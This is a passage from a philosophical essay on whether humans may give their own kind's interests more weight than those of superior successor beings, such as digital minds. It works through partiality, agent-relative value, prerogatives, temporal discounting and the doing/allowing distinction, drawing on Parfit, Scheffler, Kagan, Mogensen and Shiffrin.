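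Handfield also thinks that the main reasons to prolong our species are partial and will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects that impartial reasons will eventually favour ending the species, so our descendants may face a tragic conflict. If partial reasons do come from people's attachments and projects, they can weaken as those attachments change. A last generation that cared more about its artificial companions than about having children would have little partial reason to want human successors.

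In *Humanity's End* (2010), Agar defends a preference for human successors that depends less on what people happen to care about. He argues that some values are relative to a species, so humans may rightly value experiences and ways of life that would have no value for beings of another kind. He uses this idea to oppose radical enhancement, which would give us capacities far beyond any human's today. He warns that we might exchange much of what makes a human life worth living for goods that only the new beings could appreciate.

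His view explains how a woman could refuse to have a superior child without believing that humans are better. She may want a child who will spend years learning the violin, and a mind that could master any instrument in a second wouldn't need the practice. We can understand this wish, and she does no one an injustice by acting on it. But if value is relative in this way, the official can say only that the human future would be better by human standards, and a superior being could say the same of its own future by its own standards.

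### Partiality before there is anyone to favour

In *Parental Partiality and Future Children*, Douglas asks whether we have as much reason to favour a child we are going to have as one we already have. In his main example, a couple who plan to have a child win £10,000 in the lottery. They could donate it to a charity that educates poor children in Africa, but they save it for their own child's education because they care more about that child's education. Common sense allows this. Douglas argues that the usual justifications for favouring one's children support the couple less strongly than they would if the child already existed.

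Some of these justifications hold that a relationship gives us reasons directly, regardless of any good that results. But before conception, the couple have not committed to the child or begun to create her, and they can't be close to her. They probably can't love her either. Suppose you phone a man as he leaves for a fertility clinic, and the call makes him fifteen minutes late, so a different sperm fertilises his partner's egg. You have changed which child they will have, but they wouldn't feel that they had lost anyone.

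Other justifications of partiality rest on the good it does, such as making love possible or advancing a worthwhile project. Since this good can come in the future, it gives the couple some reason to save. But saving can't express an attachment they don't yet have, and their project of raising a child has hardly begun. Douglas compares this with writing a novel, which is easier to give up after one page than with only the last chapter left.

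The couple might also say that they will have special duties to the child later, and shouldn't make those duties harder to fulfil. Douglas partly agrees, since giving the money away would leave them less to spend on her. But parents also owe their children special consideration in deciding how to use whatever they have, and the couple can give her that with or without the £10,000.

A few ties exist before conception, such as the genetic relationship and membership of the same family. Douglas doubts that such ties are enough to explain why we may favour our children so strongly, and he compares them with belonging to the same nation or species. This weakens the official's case, because the relationships that justify strong partiality don't yet connect him to the next humans, and their being human justifies much less partiality.

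But slight partiality may be enough to justify choosing humans if he thinks creating new lives is neither good nor bad in itself. The couple could have spent their money on children in need, whereas choosing humans deprives no one in the valley. If new lives do add value, though, the superior beings' lives are worth 90,000 units more in total, and he would have to count each unit of human well-being ten times to make the two futures equal.

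Douglas's point about projects may also help him. If humanity has a common enterprise, it is already well under way. People have worked on science, law and music for thousands of years, so there could be strong reasons to continue these projects even though the next generation doesn't exist yet. But another author can sometimes finish a novel, and superior beings might be able to finish our projects.

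The couple at the clinic didn't care which sperm fertilised the egg, but they would probably object strongly if the clinic gave them a superior digital mind to bring up instead. Since they aren't attached to any particular future child, they must want something more general, perhaps a child of their own. The official therefore has to consider whether a superior being could be one of ours.

### Could superior beings be our descendants?

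Superior successors could arise by *gradual descent*, if each generation slightly enhanced its children until, many generations later, their descendants were superior beings. They could arise by *deliberate creation*, if people built superior minds from scratch. Or they could be an *unrelated replacement*, if the last humans left the valley to superior beings from elsewhere whose history has nothing to do with ours.

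| Reason to favour the successors | Gradual descent | Deliberate creation | Unrelated replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| They have human ancestors | yes | no | no |
| We created them or brought them up | yes, for each generation and its own children | yes, for those who did so | no |
| They share our history | yes, if the changes are gradual enough | only if they grow up among us | no |
| They continue what we value | perhaps | perhaps | only if they discover it and care about it |
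| They keep humanity in existence | depends on how much humanity can change | only if humanity can include artificial members | no |
| They can value what humans rightly value | perhaps less with each generation | only if we make them so | only by luck |

Shared history, one of Hurka's two bases for partiality, most easily covers successors who descend from us gradually. *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* compares the species to a single person who changes over time. On a theory that Parfit discusses, an old woman can be the same person as a child whose life she has entirely forgotten, because an overlapping chain of memories, beliefs and desires connects them. Similarly, human nature could change completely without breaking our shared history, as long as each stage was connected closely enough to the next. Human lives have become much longer over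 the past century without cutting us off from our great-grandparents.

So partiality gives us reason to resist sudden, radical changes, but it may allow the same changes if they happen slowly enough. If each change is small, every parent can recognise her own child, but the first and last generations may have nothing in common. Imagine that our descendants fifty generations from now have none of our feelings or interests, whereas some beings we build next year love, grieve and make music much as we do. If continuity is what matters, we should favour our descendants. If Agar is right, we have more reason to favour the beings we build, and many people would find it easier to think of those beings as ours.

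In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that intelligent machines would inherit our culture and then surpass us. He thought of them as humanity's children, who would leave their ageing parents to seek their own fortunes. On his view, we have long passed on much of what matters through culture, so our successors could inherit it without our genes.

Adoption supports his point about genes, because parents have as much reason to favour an adopted child as a biological one. But adoptive parents become parents by taking responsibility for the child and bringing her up. An engineer who designs a mind and sells it has done neither. Even if a few engineers raised a superior mind as their own, it isn't clear why this would make it the child of a shepherd who has never heard of them. He might be proud of it, as a town may be proud of someone who grew up there, but nobody thinks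 the whole town has a parent's reasons to favour that person.

The comparison with children also can't justify creating such minds. Perhaps creating someone gives us reasons to favour her, as some of the philosophers Douglas discusses believe, but we acquire those reasons only by creating her. Until then, any human children we could have instead would be just as much ours. Moravec's comparison is a good answer to the claim that an artificial successor could never be one of us, but it doesn't give the official a reason to prefer such a successor.

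Accounts based on relationships do not extend to strangers who arrive after we have gone. Whether it would be bad for humanity to end this way depends on what is bad about extinction. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes three positions. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only if the way it happens is bad, so there would be nothing to regret if humans died out peacefully and by choice. Further-loss views hold that extinction is also bad because of what it ends or prevents, while pro-extinctionists think it would be better if we were gone. On a further-loss view, it matters whether the strangers could supply what would be missing. They could supply well-being, and probably science and music of their own, but they would not be continuing anything humans had begun, though they might if they came fifty years earlier and lived alongside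 the last humans.

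## Can reasons to favour one's own kind be squared with impersonal value?

Love of humanity or a shared history may give the official a reason to side with the hundred people, but it becomes harder to act on once the superior being stands to gain more than they would lose. Suppose that in the improvement case the being would gain 2,000 units, while the people would still lose 1,000 between them. The total would rise from 11,000 to 12,000. The official might then find himself believing three things:

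- The outcome with the policy is better, and not just better for the being.
- If one outcome is better than another, everyone has most reason to prefer it.
- Humans have most reason to prefer the outcome without the policy.

These beliefs can't all be true. If the official gives up his preference for the human outcome, he can still hold that it is usually a good thing for people to favour their own. If he keeps the preference, he can deny that we always have most reason to want the better outcome, or deny that either outcome is simply better, rather than better for somebody.

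The same conflict arises on a much smaller scale. In *Consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, Michael Smith describes a man called Bloggs who has $100 to give away. Bloggs gives it to his child although a stranger would benefit slightly more from the money, and hardly anyone would blame him.

### Partiality that does good

Many consequentialists, who think the right act is the one with the best results, don't blame Bloggs either. Parental love and friendship passed Singer's impartial test for loyalties, and *The Special Obligations Objection* likewise argues that utilitarians can accept many kinds of partiality on practical grounds.

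Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and Morality*, explains how a consequentialist can still love his wife for her own sake. In his example, Juan does things for his wife, Linda, because he loves her. When a friend asks about all the needier people he could help, Juan replies that the world is better when people can have relationships like theirs, and that nobody could have one if everyone kept asking who was most in need. He needn't think about the general good whenever he helps Linda, but he would try to change his way of life if he came to believe it was morally indefensible. Railton calls such a person a sophisticated consequentialist.

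Railton then supposes that Juan and Linda live apart and normally meet every other week. One week she seems depressed, and Juan pays for an extra trip to see her. He knows that the fare would do more good if he sent it to Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton thinks Juan acts wrongly. But Juan would have sent the money only if he were less devoted to Linda, and he might then have become so cynical and self-centred that he did less good over his whole life. So Juan may have the best character available to him and still act wrongly.

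The official can reason about loyalty to humanity in the same way. Suppose this loyalty makes people readier to help strangers, which produces 50,000 extra units of well-being in a generation. Suppose it also leads officials to turn down policies like ours, each of which would have produced a net gain of 1,000 units. The loyalty is worth having as long as there are fewer than fifty such policies. But if a single super-beneficiary stood to gain 100,000 units from one of them, the loyalty would do more harm than good, and by Railton's reasoning people should try to lose it.

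Even when the loyalty is worth having, the official does the wrong thing each time he acts on it against the general good. The hundred people wanted to hear that he was right, but he can say only that he has a good character. He also probably lacks Juan's excuse. Juan can't be devoted to Linda while treating her sadness as just one of the world's troubles. But a government department can easily have a rule that favours humans in ordinary business and makes an exception when another being has far more at stake.

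Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, gives a different practical reason for partiality. We can usually predict more accurately what will help people we know than what will help strangers, so we can expect to do more good by concentrating on the people we know. He compares this to policing a football match, where officers may keep better order if each looks after one section of the crowd than if they all roam around looking for trouble.

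Humans know a great deal about what is good for humans but might know very little about what is good for a superior being. If the official thinks the policy has only a 40 per cent chance of giving the being its 2,000 units, and would otherwise give it nothing, the expected gain is 800 and he should protect the people. If the chance rises above 50 per cent, he should adopt the policy. The being could make him more confident by telling him what it needs. And if it understood humans better than they understand themselves, by Jackson's reasoning it should be in charge of our welfare as well as its own.

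A post on Crooked Timber (2003) calls Jackson's claims about how efficient it is for everyone to look after their own "bold". It defends partiality by asking what kind of world we would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who in it we would be. Its author thinks he would prefer a world in which parents love their children to one in which everyone maximises the general good. This test gives less support to loyalty to humanity. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the hundred people or the superior being could expect about 109 units without the policy and about 119 with it. She might still reject the policy because she would almost certainly be one of the people who lost. But that would be caution about her own prospects, and it would equally favour a hundred superior beings if they were in the people's place.

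Smith thinks the complaint about consequentialism and our nearest and dearest is best understood as the charge that consequentialism defeats itself. If enough of us tried to maximise impersonal value, we would give up the projects that make our lives worth living, and we would all be worse off. A consequentialist can answer by recommending partiality. But if humans gave up their projects for superior beings who gained far more, humans would be worse off and the outcome would be better by consequentialist standards, so consequentialists would have no reason to recommend partiality.

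Cocking and Oakley (1995) object that Railton hasn't reconciled even friendship with impersonal value, because Juan's attachment to Linda is still conditional, whatever his day-to-day motives. Linda might well be hurt to learn that he would try to become less devoted to her if their marriage stopped being for the best. This objection is much weaker against a conditional loyalty to humanity. Most people think better of a patriot who would oppose his country's unjust wars than of one who would support all its wars.

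Cottingham's appeal to what human flourishing requires is a good defence of love and friendship, since people who cared no more about their own friends, children and projects than about anyone else's would hardly be living human lives. But people have flourished for thousands of years without ever having to weigh a human loss against a superior being's gain, so it is hard to see why flourishing requires a preference for humans in such cases.

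Someone who follows Cottingham also has to explain why human flourishing should settle the question. If it matters because it is part of the general good, the flourishing of superior beings matters for the same reason, and a large enough gain to them will again outweigh the harm to humans. If human flourishing is the only standard, the official can reject the policy however much the superior beings would gain, but he has assumed the preference for humans that he was trying to justify.

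### Reasons that compete with value

Nagel thinks some of our reasons don't depend on the general good. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he discusses someone who badly wants to climb Kilimanjaro. This person has a reason to train and save for the trip, but strangers have no reason to want him to reach the top. His reason depends on his having taken up this aim, whereas we have reason to relieve pain whatever our aims are. So the value of an outcome can give everyone a reason to bring it about, and each person can also have reasons of her own that compete with that one.

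Scheffler reaches a similar conclusion in "Relationships and Responsibilities" (1997) by asking what it is to value a relationship. He argues that a woman who values a friendship for its own sake must see her friend's needs as giving her reasons that a stranger's equal needs don't. If she saw no such reasons, we wouldn't believe that she valued the friendship. So unless people are generally mistaken to value their relationships, such reasons exist, and nobody has to show that acting on them does good overall.

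Nagel and Scheffler's examples are better than the official's. A person who didn't care whether humanity flourished would have no more reason to favour it than a person with no interest in mountains has to climb Kilimanjaro. Scheffler later extended his argument to people who value belonging to a group. He argued that their membership gives them reason to do their share, as the group's norms define it. A choir or a trade union has such norms, but humanity has none that define each person's share. Someone who values being human may therefore rightly feel that this gives her special reasons to act, but have very little idea what she should do.

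If there are such reasons, the official needs a way to weigh them against the 1,000 units of good the policy would do on balance. Sidgwick feared that there might be no way to do this. He held that reason requires each of us to aim at the general good. But he also thought that the difference between one individual and another is real and fundamental, so it is rational for each of us to be especially concerned with how our own life goes. He found no further principle that could decide between these two aims. Philosophers call this problem the dualism of practical reason.

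Duty and self-interest would never conflict if God rewarded everyone who served the general good, but Sidgwick didn't think moral philosophers could prove that God does so. Near the end of *The Methods of Ethics*, he concludes that without some such guarantee, practical reason is divided against itself. When we had to choose between our own happiness and everyone's, we couldn't settle the matter by reason and would act on whichever of our non-rational impulses was stronger.

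A conflict between loyalty to humanity and the general good may have the same structure. If nothing ranks the two, the official makes no mistake when he turns down 2,000 units for the being. But he would also make no mistake if he turned down two million, if he refused when the people stood to lose only a hundredth of a unit each, or if he sacrificed all hundred people to give the being slightly more than they lost. This is far too permissive in both directions. It doesn't give the people the protection they wanted, because nobody could criticise the official whatever he did.

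Parfit rejected this part of Sidgwick's view. In *On What Matters* (2011), he argues that we can compare personal and impartial reasons, though only very roughly. A woman might have sufficient reason either to save her own life or to save the lives of several strangers, but she wouldn't have sufficient reason to spare herself a minute's discomfort if she could save a million people instead. If Parfit is right, the official may choose either way in a wide range of cases, but his loyalty can't justify turning down a gain that is large enough.

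It might be easier to see how the two kinds of reason could be comparable if they have a common source. Everyone has some reason to relieve a man's pain, and perhaps his friends have a stronger version of the same reason because of what they have shared with him. If shared humanity strengthens reasons in the same way, the people's losses and the being's gain give the official reasons of the same basic sort, and the question is then how much his tie to the people strengthens the reasons their losses give him. The answer may be vague, but so are many everyday comparisons, such as how much more we should do for a cousin than for a neighbour.

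### Is anything simply good?

Some philosophers would say that the official went wrong when he first called the outcome with the policy "better". We usually say for whom or as what something is better. In examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory*, lettuce is better *for you* than Oreos, and Mack may be a better *thief* than Jack. Peter Geach argued in 1956 that "good" always works in something like this way. We can't say whether a thing is big until we know what sort of thing it is, since a big flea is a small animal. Similarly, a good thief may be a bad man.

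Judith Jarvis Thomson holds that things are good only in particular ways, such as good for someone or good at something, and that nothing is just plain good. Philippa Foot, in "Utilitarianism and the Virtues" (1985), argues that consequentialists haven't given a clear sense to the idea of a best state of affairs that we must all try to bring about. If they are right, the policy is better for the being and worse for the people, and neither outcome is better in the sense the official had in mind. Korsgaard's idea that value is "tethered" leads to much the same conclusion.

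This conclusion doesn't fit everything we say. When people hear that an earthquake has killed thousands, they think it is bad that it happened, and they don't mean that it was bad for them or bad as an example of an earthquake. Foot would answer that they are speaking as benevolent people, who want others to do well. She allows that benevolence gives some sense to the idea of a good outcome, but thinks other virtues, especially justice, limit what we may do to produce one.

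Suppose the official accepts all this and says that he simply prefers humans. His critic can't reply that he has chosen the worse outcome. But she can call him callous, as she would a man who let a stranger drown to keep his shoes dry. We can recognise callousness, cruelty, unfairness and meanness without first ranking outcomes. How mean someone is depends partly on how much others stand to gain. If a hundred people wouldn't each give up a hundredth of a unit so that another being could have two million, the critic could call them mean without believing that anything is simply good.

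She still has to explain why these are faults when the victim belongs to another kind, and Foot's later theory may make this harder. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Foot explains the virtues by what humans need to live well as the kind of creature they are. A wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join in the hunt is defective, and so is a human who breaks promises, because humans can't manage without trusting one another. This theory doesn't obviously require the official to be generous to a superior being, just as a wolf doesn't have to share food with other species to be a good wolf. It might even support loyalty to one's own kind.

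But a superior being could use the same theory to defend ignoring *us*, if beings of its kind lived well without caring about humans. The critic has a stronger argument if it starts with the victim. Cruelty to a stranger is wrong mainly because of what it does to the stranger, and a being that can suffer, or protest that we are treating it unfairly, can be a victim of cruelty or unfairness whatever its kind. On this view, the official must at least be able to justify his preference to the being, and saying that he just prefers humans does little to justify it.

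### Better relative to whom?

Amartya Sen and Douglas Portmore keep the idea that we are always allowed to bring about the best outcome, but they make "best" relative to the person choosing. Sen asks why Desdemona's death should have the same moral value from the position of Othello, her husband, lover and killer, as from the position of someone who wasn't involved. In our case, the policy might make the outcome worse relative to humans and better relative to the being. If each side counts its own kind's units three times, the outcome is 1,000 units worse relative to humans and 5,000 units better relative to the being.

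The same move seems to explain why we shouldn't commit one murder to prevent two. Schroeder (2007), in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and ‘Good’*, imagines that Franz could murder someone to stop Hans and Jens from each committing a murder. If there is only one ranking of outcomes, Franz's murder can't be worse than Hans's and Jens's together while Hans's is also worse than Franz's and Jens's together. But the first claim could be true relative to Franz and the second relative to Hans.

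Schroeder doubts that we understand what "better relative to" means. It can't mean "better for", because keeping a promise is sometimes worse for the person who keeps it, and the theory must still rank keeping it as better relative to her. It also can't mean "better from her point of view", if that means only that she believes it is better. We would then be explaining why Franz mustn't murder by attributing to him a false belief that his murders are worse than other people's.

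To show how little the theory explains, Schroeder invents "Agent-Relative Orangeology", according to which each person ought to bring about whatever is most orange relative to them. Nobody knows what it means for something to be orange relative to someone. But if "good relative to" is only a name for whatever relation makes the theory yield the right instructions, we could call that relation "orange" instead, and the theory would lose only its appeal. Schroeder adds that Nagel distinguished two kinds of reason and then simply assumed there were two matching kinds of value.

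*Not So Promising After All* (Schroeder 2006) raises a further, logical problem for Portmore. Suppose that "best" means best relative to the speaker. When the official says that everyone may bring about the best outcome, he means that the superior being may bring about the outcome that is best relative to *him*. But according to the theory, the being ought to bring about the outcome that is best relative to *it*, which is a different one. So if the theory is true, what the official said is false. *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value* argues more generally that if we base all reasons on value, we can't also believe in agent-relative restrictions on bringing about the impartially best outcome.

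Portmore has since explained the ranking by what each person has most reason to want. This gives "better relative to" a clear sense, since a father has more reason to want his own child to survive than a stranger's. But if our reasons explain the ranking, the ranking can't give us those reasons. The official might as well say directly that he has an agent-relative reason to favour humans, since calling the policy worse relative to humans names his view without adding any argument for it.

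### If we may, so may they

If humans have an agent-relative reason to favour their own kind, superior beings have a matching reason to favour theirs. The official can still pass Richard Hare's test for moral judgments, although some people take this symmetry to show that the preference is arbitrary. The test is that a person who makes a moral judgment about herself must be willing to make it about anyone in a similar position. The official's principle is that everyone may favour their own kind, which mentions no kind in particular. He can agree that if the being were in charge, it could turn down a policy that would leave it 1,000 units worse off and give each of the hundred people 20.

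Passing Hare's test doesn't prove much. "Everyone may favour their own race" is just as universal, and a consistent racist can accept that people of other races may favour their own. Passing the test shows that the official isn't claiming a privilege he denies to others, but he still has to explain why a kind is the right sort of group to favour, for example by appealing to what its members have done together.

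The principle may also benefit superior beings much more than humans. It lets humans keep what they have while they control most of the resources, but it would also let superior beings keep nearly everything if they came to control it. Humans who had relied on the principle earlier could hardly call this unfair. Anyone unsure which kind will be more powerful in a hundred years should be wary of relying on it.

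### When loyalty defeats itself

If every kind favours its own, every kind may end up worse off. Parfit (1979) raised this problem for parents in *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?* and developed it in *Reasons and Persons*. In one of his examples, two strangers who can't communicate each have four children in mortal danger. Each can save one of his own children or three of the other's. If both put their own children first, two children survive, but if neither does, six survive, three from each family.

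Suppose humans and superior beings can each secure either 5 units for themselves or 10 for the other kind, and neither's choice will affect the other's.

| | Superior beings favour themselves | Superior beings help humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans favour themselves | humans 5, superior beings 5 | humans 15, superior beings 0 |
| Humans help superior beings | humans 0, superior beings 15 | humans 10, superior beings 10 |

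Humans get 5 more units by favouring themselves, whatever the superior beings do, and the same holds for the superior beings, whatever humans do. But if both kinds favour themselves, each gets 5, whereas if neither did, each would get 10. Parfit calls a theory "directly collectively self-defeating" when it is certain that, if everyone follows it successfully, the aims it gives each of them will be achieved less well than if nobody had followed it.

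This objection doesn't assume that there is any impersonal value. A loyal human wants humans to do well, and in this case humans do worse because both sides are loyal. An egoist can dismiss a similar problem, because egoism is a theory about what it is rational for one individual to do. But Parfit thinks that a morality is supposed to tell us how we should *all* act, so it shouldn't fail when we all succeed in following it. Adams (1989) reports in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal* that Parfit compares common-sense morality with consequentialism and the self-interest theory, and holds that only common-sense morality "fails in its own terms".

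Parfit proposes revising common-sense morality for these cases, so that ideally nobody gives priority to their own. If some people won't cooperate, each of us should still cooperate when enough others will to make the cooperators' own people better off. When there are only two kinds, both must cooperate, since humans who helped superior beings and got no help in return would end up with nothing. If the two kinds could talk to each other, loyalty to its own kind would be reason enough for each to offer help in exchange for a promise of help.

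A human who cares only about humans can have a good reason to treat superior beings' interests as equal to ours, but only when those beings can do something for humans in return. In the creation case, superior beings don't exist yet, so they can't favour themselves, help humans or promise anything. Humans choose between 5 units for themselves and 10 for beings who will exist only if humans give up the 5. Humans who want what is best for humans achieve that by favouring themselves, so Parfit's objection doesn't apply here.

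The new beings might later benefit their creators in return. But they would make that choice knowing what humans had already done and unable to change it. If humans had good evidence that the beings would be grateful, creating them might be a sensible investment, and a loyal human could favour it without revising her morality. Without such evidence, she couldn't get it by making a deal with beings who don't yet exist.

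Reciprocity partly returns if we imagine a long series of kinds, each of which can keep 5 units or give 10 to the next kind. If they all keep their units, each gets 5. If they all give, every kind after the first gets at least 10, but the first gets nothing because no kind came before it. Humans would be the first kind, though each generation of humans has received a great deal from earlier ones.

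Parfit recognises that his argument doesn't apply to people in this position. Nearly everyone would do better in a world where strangers help one another, but the rich and powerful might not, since they have bodyguards and servants. We could ask them to choose as if they didn't know they were rich. Parfit doesn't use this device against common-sense morality, because he is addressing people who already hold a moral view, and he can't insist that they set aside their knowledge of which children are theirs.

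Superior beings might one day be so capable that humans could offer them nothing worth having. They would then lose nothing by ignoring us, and their loyalty to their own kind wouldn't be self-defeating. Parfit's argument gives two kinds a reason to help each other only when each has something to offer, so it gives the stronger kind no reason to help one that is entirely at its mercy.

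## How much may we refuse to give up, and what may be imposed on us?

An official who gives human losses one per cent more weight than other losses may turn down the policy if the being stands to gain 1,000 units, but not if it stands to gain 1,011. So if humans have any reason to favour their own kind, the equal-weight claim no longer settles what the official should do. The serious disagreement is about how much superior beings must stand to gain before humans may no longer refuse.

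The two forms of partiality in *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* lead to very different limits. If partiality only breaks ties, the limit is 1,000 units. Pugh and colleagues cite McMahan's view that loyalty to our species could justify at most doing "marginally more" for humans. If partiality is strong enough to justify saving humanity instead of a more valuable alien civilisation, the limit is higher, but Pugh and colleagues don't say by how much.

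### A limit on what we owe

Most of us believe we may give our own welfare some priority, but not absolute priority. In an example from *Innumerate Ethics* (Parfit 1978), a man may perhaps save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, but he ought to save the stranger's life rather than his own umbrella.

A theory of this kind appears in Scheffler (1994), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*. Scheffler would give each person a prerogative, which is a permission to give her own interests more weight than they have impersonally. She may then choose a worse outcome, as long as it isn't worse by more than a certain proportion of what the better one would cost her. Kagan, in *Recent Work on the Limits of Obligation*, finds Scheffler's wording garbled and offers a clearer version. If *M* is the largest number by which a person may multiply her own losses, she may refuse a sacrifice of size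 *S* that would give others a gain of size *G* whenever

*G* ≤ *M* × *S*

With a multiplier of 10, people who would lose 1,000 units may refuse a policy that gives the being any gain up to 10,000. If the being stood to gain 10,001, they would have to accept the policy. They may also accept it for a smaller gain, because refusing is optional. Kagan thinks Nagel has trouble explaining this option, because if our personal reasons outweigh the general good, it is hard to see how we could be permitted to sacrifice ourselves for it.

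But Scheffler's formula applies to a person's own interests, and the official loses nothing under the policy. One of the hundred could use the formula, but if she were deciding for everyone, she could multiply only her own loss. Her 10 units would count as 100, which added to the other people's 990 makes 1,090, so she could refuse the gain only if it were no larger than that. The limit rises to 10,000 if each person decides separately whether to give up her own 10 units to provide a hundredth of the gain. An official who decides for all of them needs a prerogative that belongs to the people as a group.

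An example in Mogensen's *The only ethical argument for positive δ* makes this idea easier to accept. Three people are drowning, and two mothers can save exactly two of them if they work together. One is the first mother's son, another is the second mother's daughter, and the third is a stranger to everyone. Neither mother has a reason of her own to prefer the other's child to the stranger, yet *together* they have most reason to save their two children. In the same way, humans might together have reason to protect humans, although each of us is close to very few of them. Mogensen leaves open exactly how a group gets such reasons from its members.

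If the people do have a shared prerogative, the official may use it on their behalf, much as a lawyer may refuse a settlement for her clients. But he may not give away their units, although they may. Shulman and Bostrom point out that many non-consequentialist theories treat giving away one's own possessions as admirable but optional, and giving away other people's as wrong.

Scheffler doesn't say how large the multiplier should be, or whether some sacrifices are so great that morality can never require them. The second question becomes urgent if the being is a super-beneficiary that gains 20,000 units every time the people give up 1,000. Each gain exceeds the limit of 10,000, so the people may not refuse, and after ten transfers they have nothing left. They therefore need a limit on their total sacrifice as well as on each single one.

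Kagan's deeper complaint is that Scheffler never explains why we should have a prerogative at all. People do care more about their own projects than an impartial observer would, but we don't generally regard an act as permissible just because people will do it anyway. Kagan suggests that a defender could appeal to the value of commitments and close relationships, which might not survive if we always had to do the most good. This argument gives more support to protecting one's marriage than to protecting one's species.

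### How steeply may loyalty discount?

We can estimate the largest plausible multiplier from a debate about future generations. Economists often give later well-being less weight simply because it is later. In his work on climate change, William Nordhaus reduced its weight by 1.5 per cent a year. At that rate, one unit of well-being today has the same weight as 1,710 units five hundred years from now, or about three million in a thousand years. Most moral philosophers reject such discounting, because when a person is born doesn't affect how bad her pain is.

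Mogensen thinks partiality can justify giving somewhat less weight to later generations. The next generation are our children, the one after that our grandchildren, and our ties to later generations grow weaker still. He thinks morality requires some of this partiality and permits much more.

Mogensen also argues that partiality can't keep reducing the weight of future people for ever. Partiality adds to the concern we owe everyone, so when a tie weakens, only the addition shrinks. Our remotest descendants must therefore still count for at least as much as strangers alive today. He thinks it would be excessive clan loyalty to value one of us as much as 1,710 living strangers, and suggests that the weight of future people should never fall below about one five-hundredth of ours.

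If we apply the same figure to superior beings, the people could refuse any gain up to 500,000 units. Even this extraordinary loyalty would not stop the earlier sequence of replacements if new lives count in full, because the gain at each step is a thousand times the loss. Mogensen similarly concludes that future humans may be so numerous that we have to make very great sacrifices for them even after discounting. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, agree that discounting of this kind is too slight to challenge longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is among our most important moral priorities.

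So no finite multiplier protects humans from beings that are efficient enough. If we may refuse no matter how large the gain is, it must be for a different kind of reason.

### Taking and not giving

Pushing a man into a lake does harm, while walking past a drowning man allows it. Many people think that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing an equal harm, even when the motives and results are the same. This view casts doubt on the fifth assumption, that imposing a harm weighs no more than withholding an equal benefit. If imposing the harm is worse, the official should refuse to impose an equal exchange on the people even if he has no loyalty to humanity.

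A prerogative also seems to need this distinction. Kagan objects that Scheffler's formula takes account of how much others lose, but not of whether we cause the loss. Most people think they needn't pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. But a multiplier large enough to justify keeping the money would also justify killing a rich uncle to inherit $10,000.

The same thing happens in the running case. With a multiplier of 10, the people may take 10,000 units from a richer being to gain 1,000 for themselves. The being may likewise take all of the hundred people's 10,000 units to gain 1,000 for itself. A constraint against doing harm would rule out both, but Scheffler doesn't accept such a constraint.

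He does accept that we must often avoid harming people even when we needn't help them. Someone who must refrain from killing can do almost anything else, whereas someone who must rescue a person may have to give up an afternoon. But the usual view is that the duty not to harm is stronger even when both duties demand equal sacrifice. Scheffler thinks that people who say this are only restating their verdict. Scheffler (1985) also explains that constraints against harming can seem paradoxical, since they may forbid us to harm one innocent person even when doing so would minimise the number of innocent people who suffer comparable harm.

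Warren Quinn offered a better explanation in 1989. He argued that a person's body and life belong to her, and that they would belong to the community instead if others could use them whenever this did the most good. This explains why the official mustn't take a kidney from a healthy woman to cure two patients. Under Quinn's argument, superior beings have the same protection against us.

Quinn's argument is strongest if the 10 units are part of the people's health. If they are instead each person's share of a public electricity supply, it isn't obvious that the official harms anyone by sending some of the electricity elsewhere. Shulman and Bostrom describe a similar problem with a basic income that governments pay to everybody. If digital minds multiply quickly, equal payments would soon be too small to keep a human alive. A government that gave equal weight to benefiting each human and digital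 mind would send most of the money to minds that are cheap to run, because the money that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind alive for a year. Humans could then lose what they live on without anyone attacking them or stealing their property.

Some philosophers suspect that the complaint about excessive demands already relies on the distinction between doing and allowing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* attributes this argument to David Sobel. If the people say that a loss of 1,000 units is too much to ask, the being can reply that they are asking at least as much of it when they tell it to go without. The entry replies that some demands don't fit this pattern. A duty not to kill someone even to save your own life demands a great deal, although by obeying it you would only be allowing yourself to die. So the people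 can object to the size of the sacrifice without assuming that taking is always worse than not giving. But that doesn't explain why the being has to accept a loss of the same size.

Partiality may affect what we are permitted to do to our own kind as well as how much we must help others. Parfit thought that special relations make no difference when we inflict grave harms, but Mogensen disagrees. It may be permissible to turn a runaway trolley away from five people towards one, but most of us think this is much harder to justify, and perhaps wrong, if the one is your own child. By the same logic, a human official has an extra reason not to impose the policy on humans. But it doesn't follow that he may harm a superior being to spare them, just as a father who may refuse to turn the trolley towards his daughter may not therefore push a stranger in front of it.

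### Harm for the sake of a pure benefit

Seana Shiffrin argued in 1999 that benefits justify harms much less easily than people suppose. A rescuer may break an unconscious woman's arm if that is the only way to save her from drowning, because he spares her a greater harm. But suppose a rich man can share his fortune with the people of a neighbouring island only by dropping blocks of gold from a plane. He tries not to hit anyone, but one block breaks an islander's arm. The islander keeps the gold and might be better off overall. Shiffrin thinks the rich man has still wronged him, because he harmed him without his consent just to give him a *pure benefit*, one that neither prevents nor removes a harm.

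The islander at least gets some gold, but under the policy the people bear the loss and someone else benefits. So if Shiffrin is right about the island, the objection to the policy is even stronger. The being already has a life worth 1,000 units, and adding another 1,000 looks like a pure benefit. Creating the being also looks like a pure benefit, since nobody suffers by never existing.

Shiffrin's argument protects us mainly from those who would sacrifice us to make happy beings happier, and it gives us no protection if the being is suffering. Suppose an illness has reduced the worth of the being's life from 2,000 units to 1,000, and the people's units would cure it. The gain would then remove a harm. Superior beings could have many claims of this kind, because a mind capable of pleasures beyond ours might also be capable of pains beyond ours.

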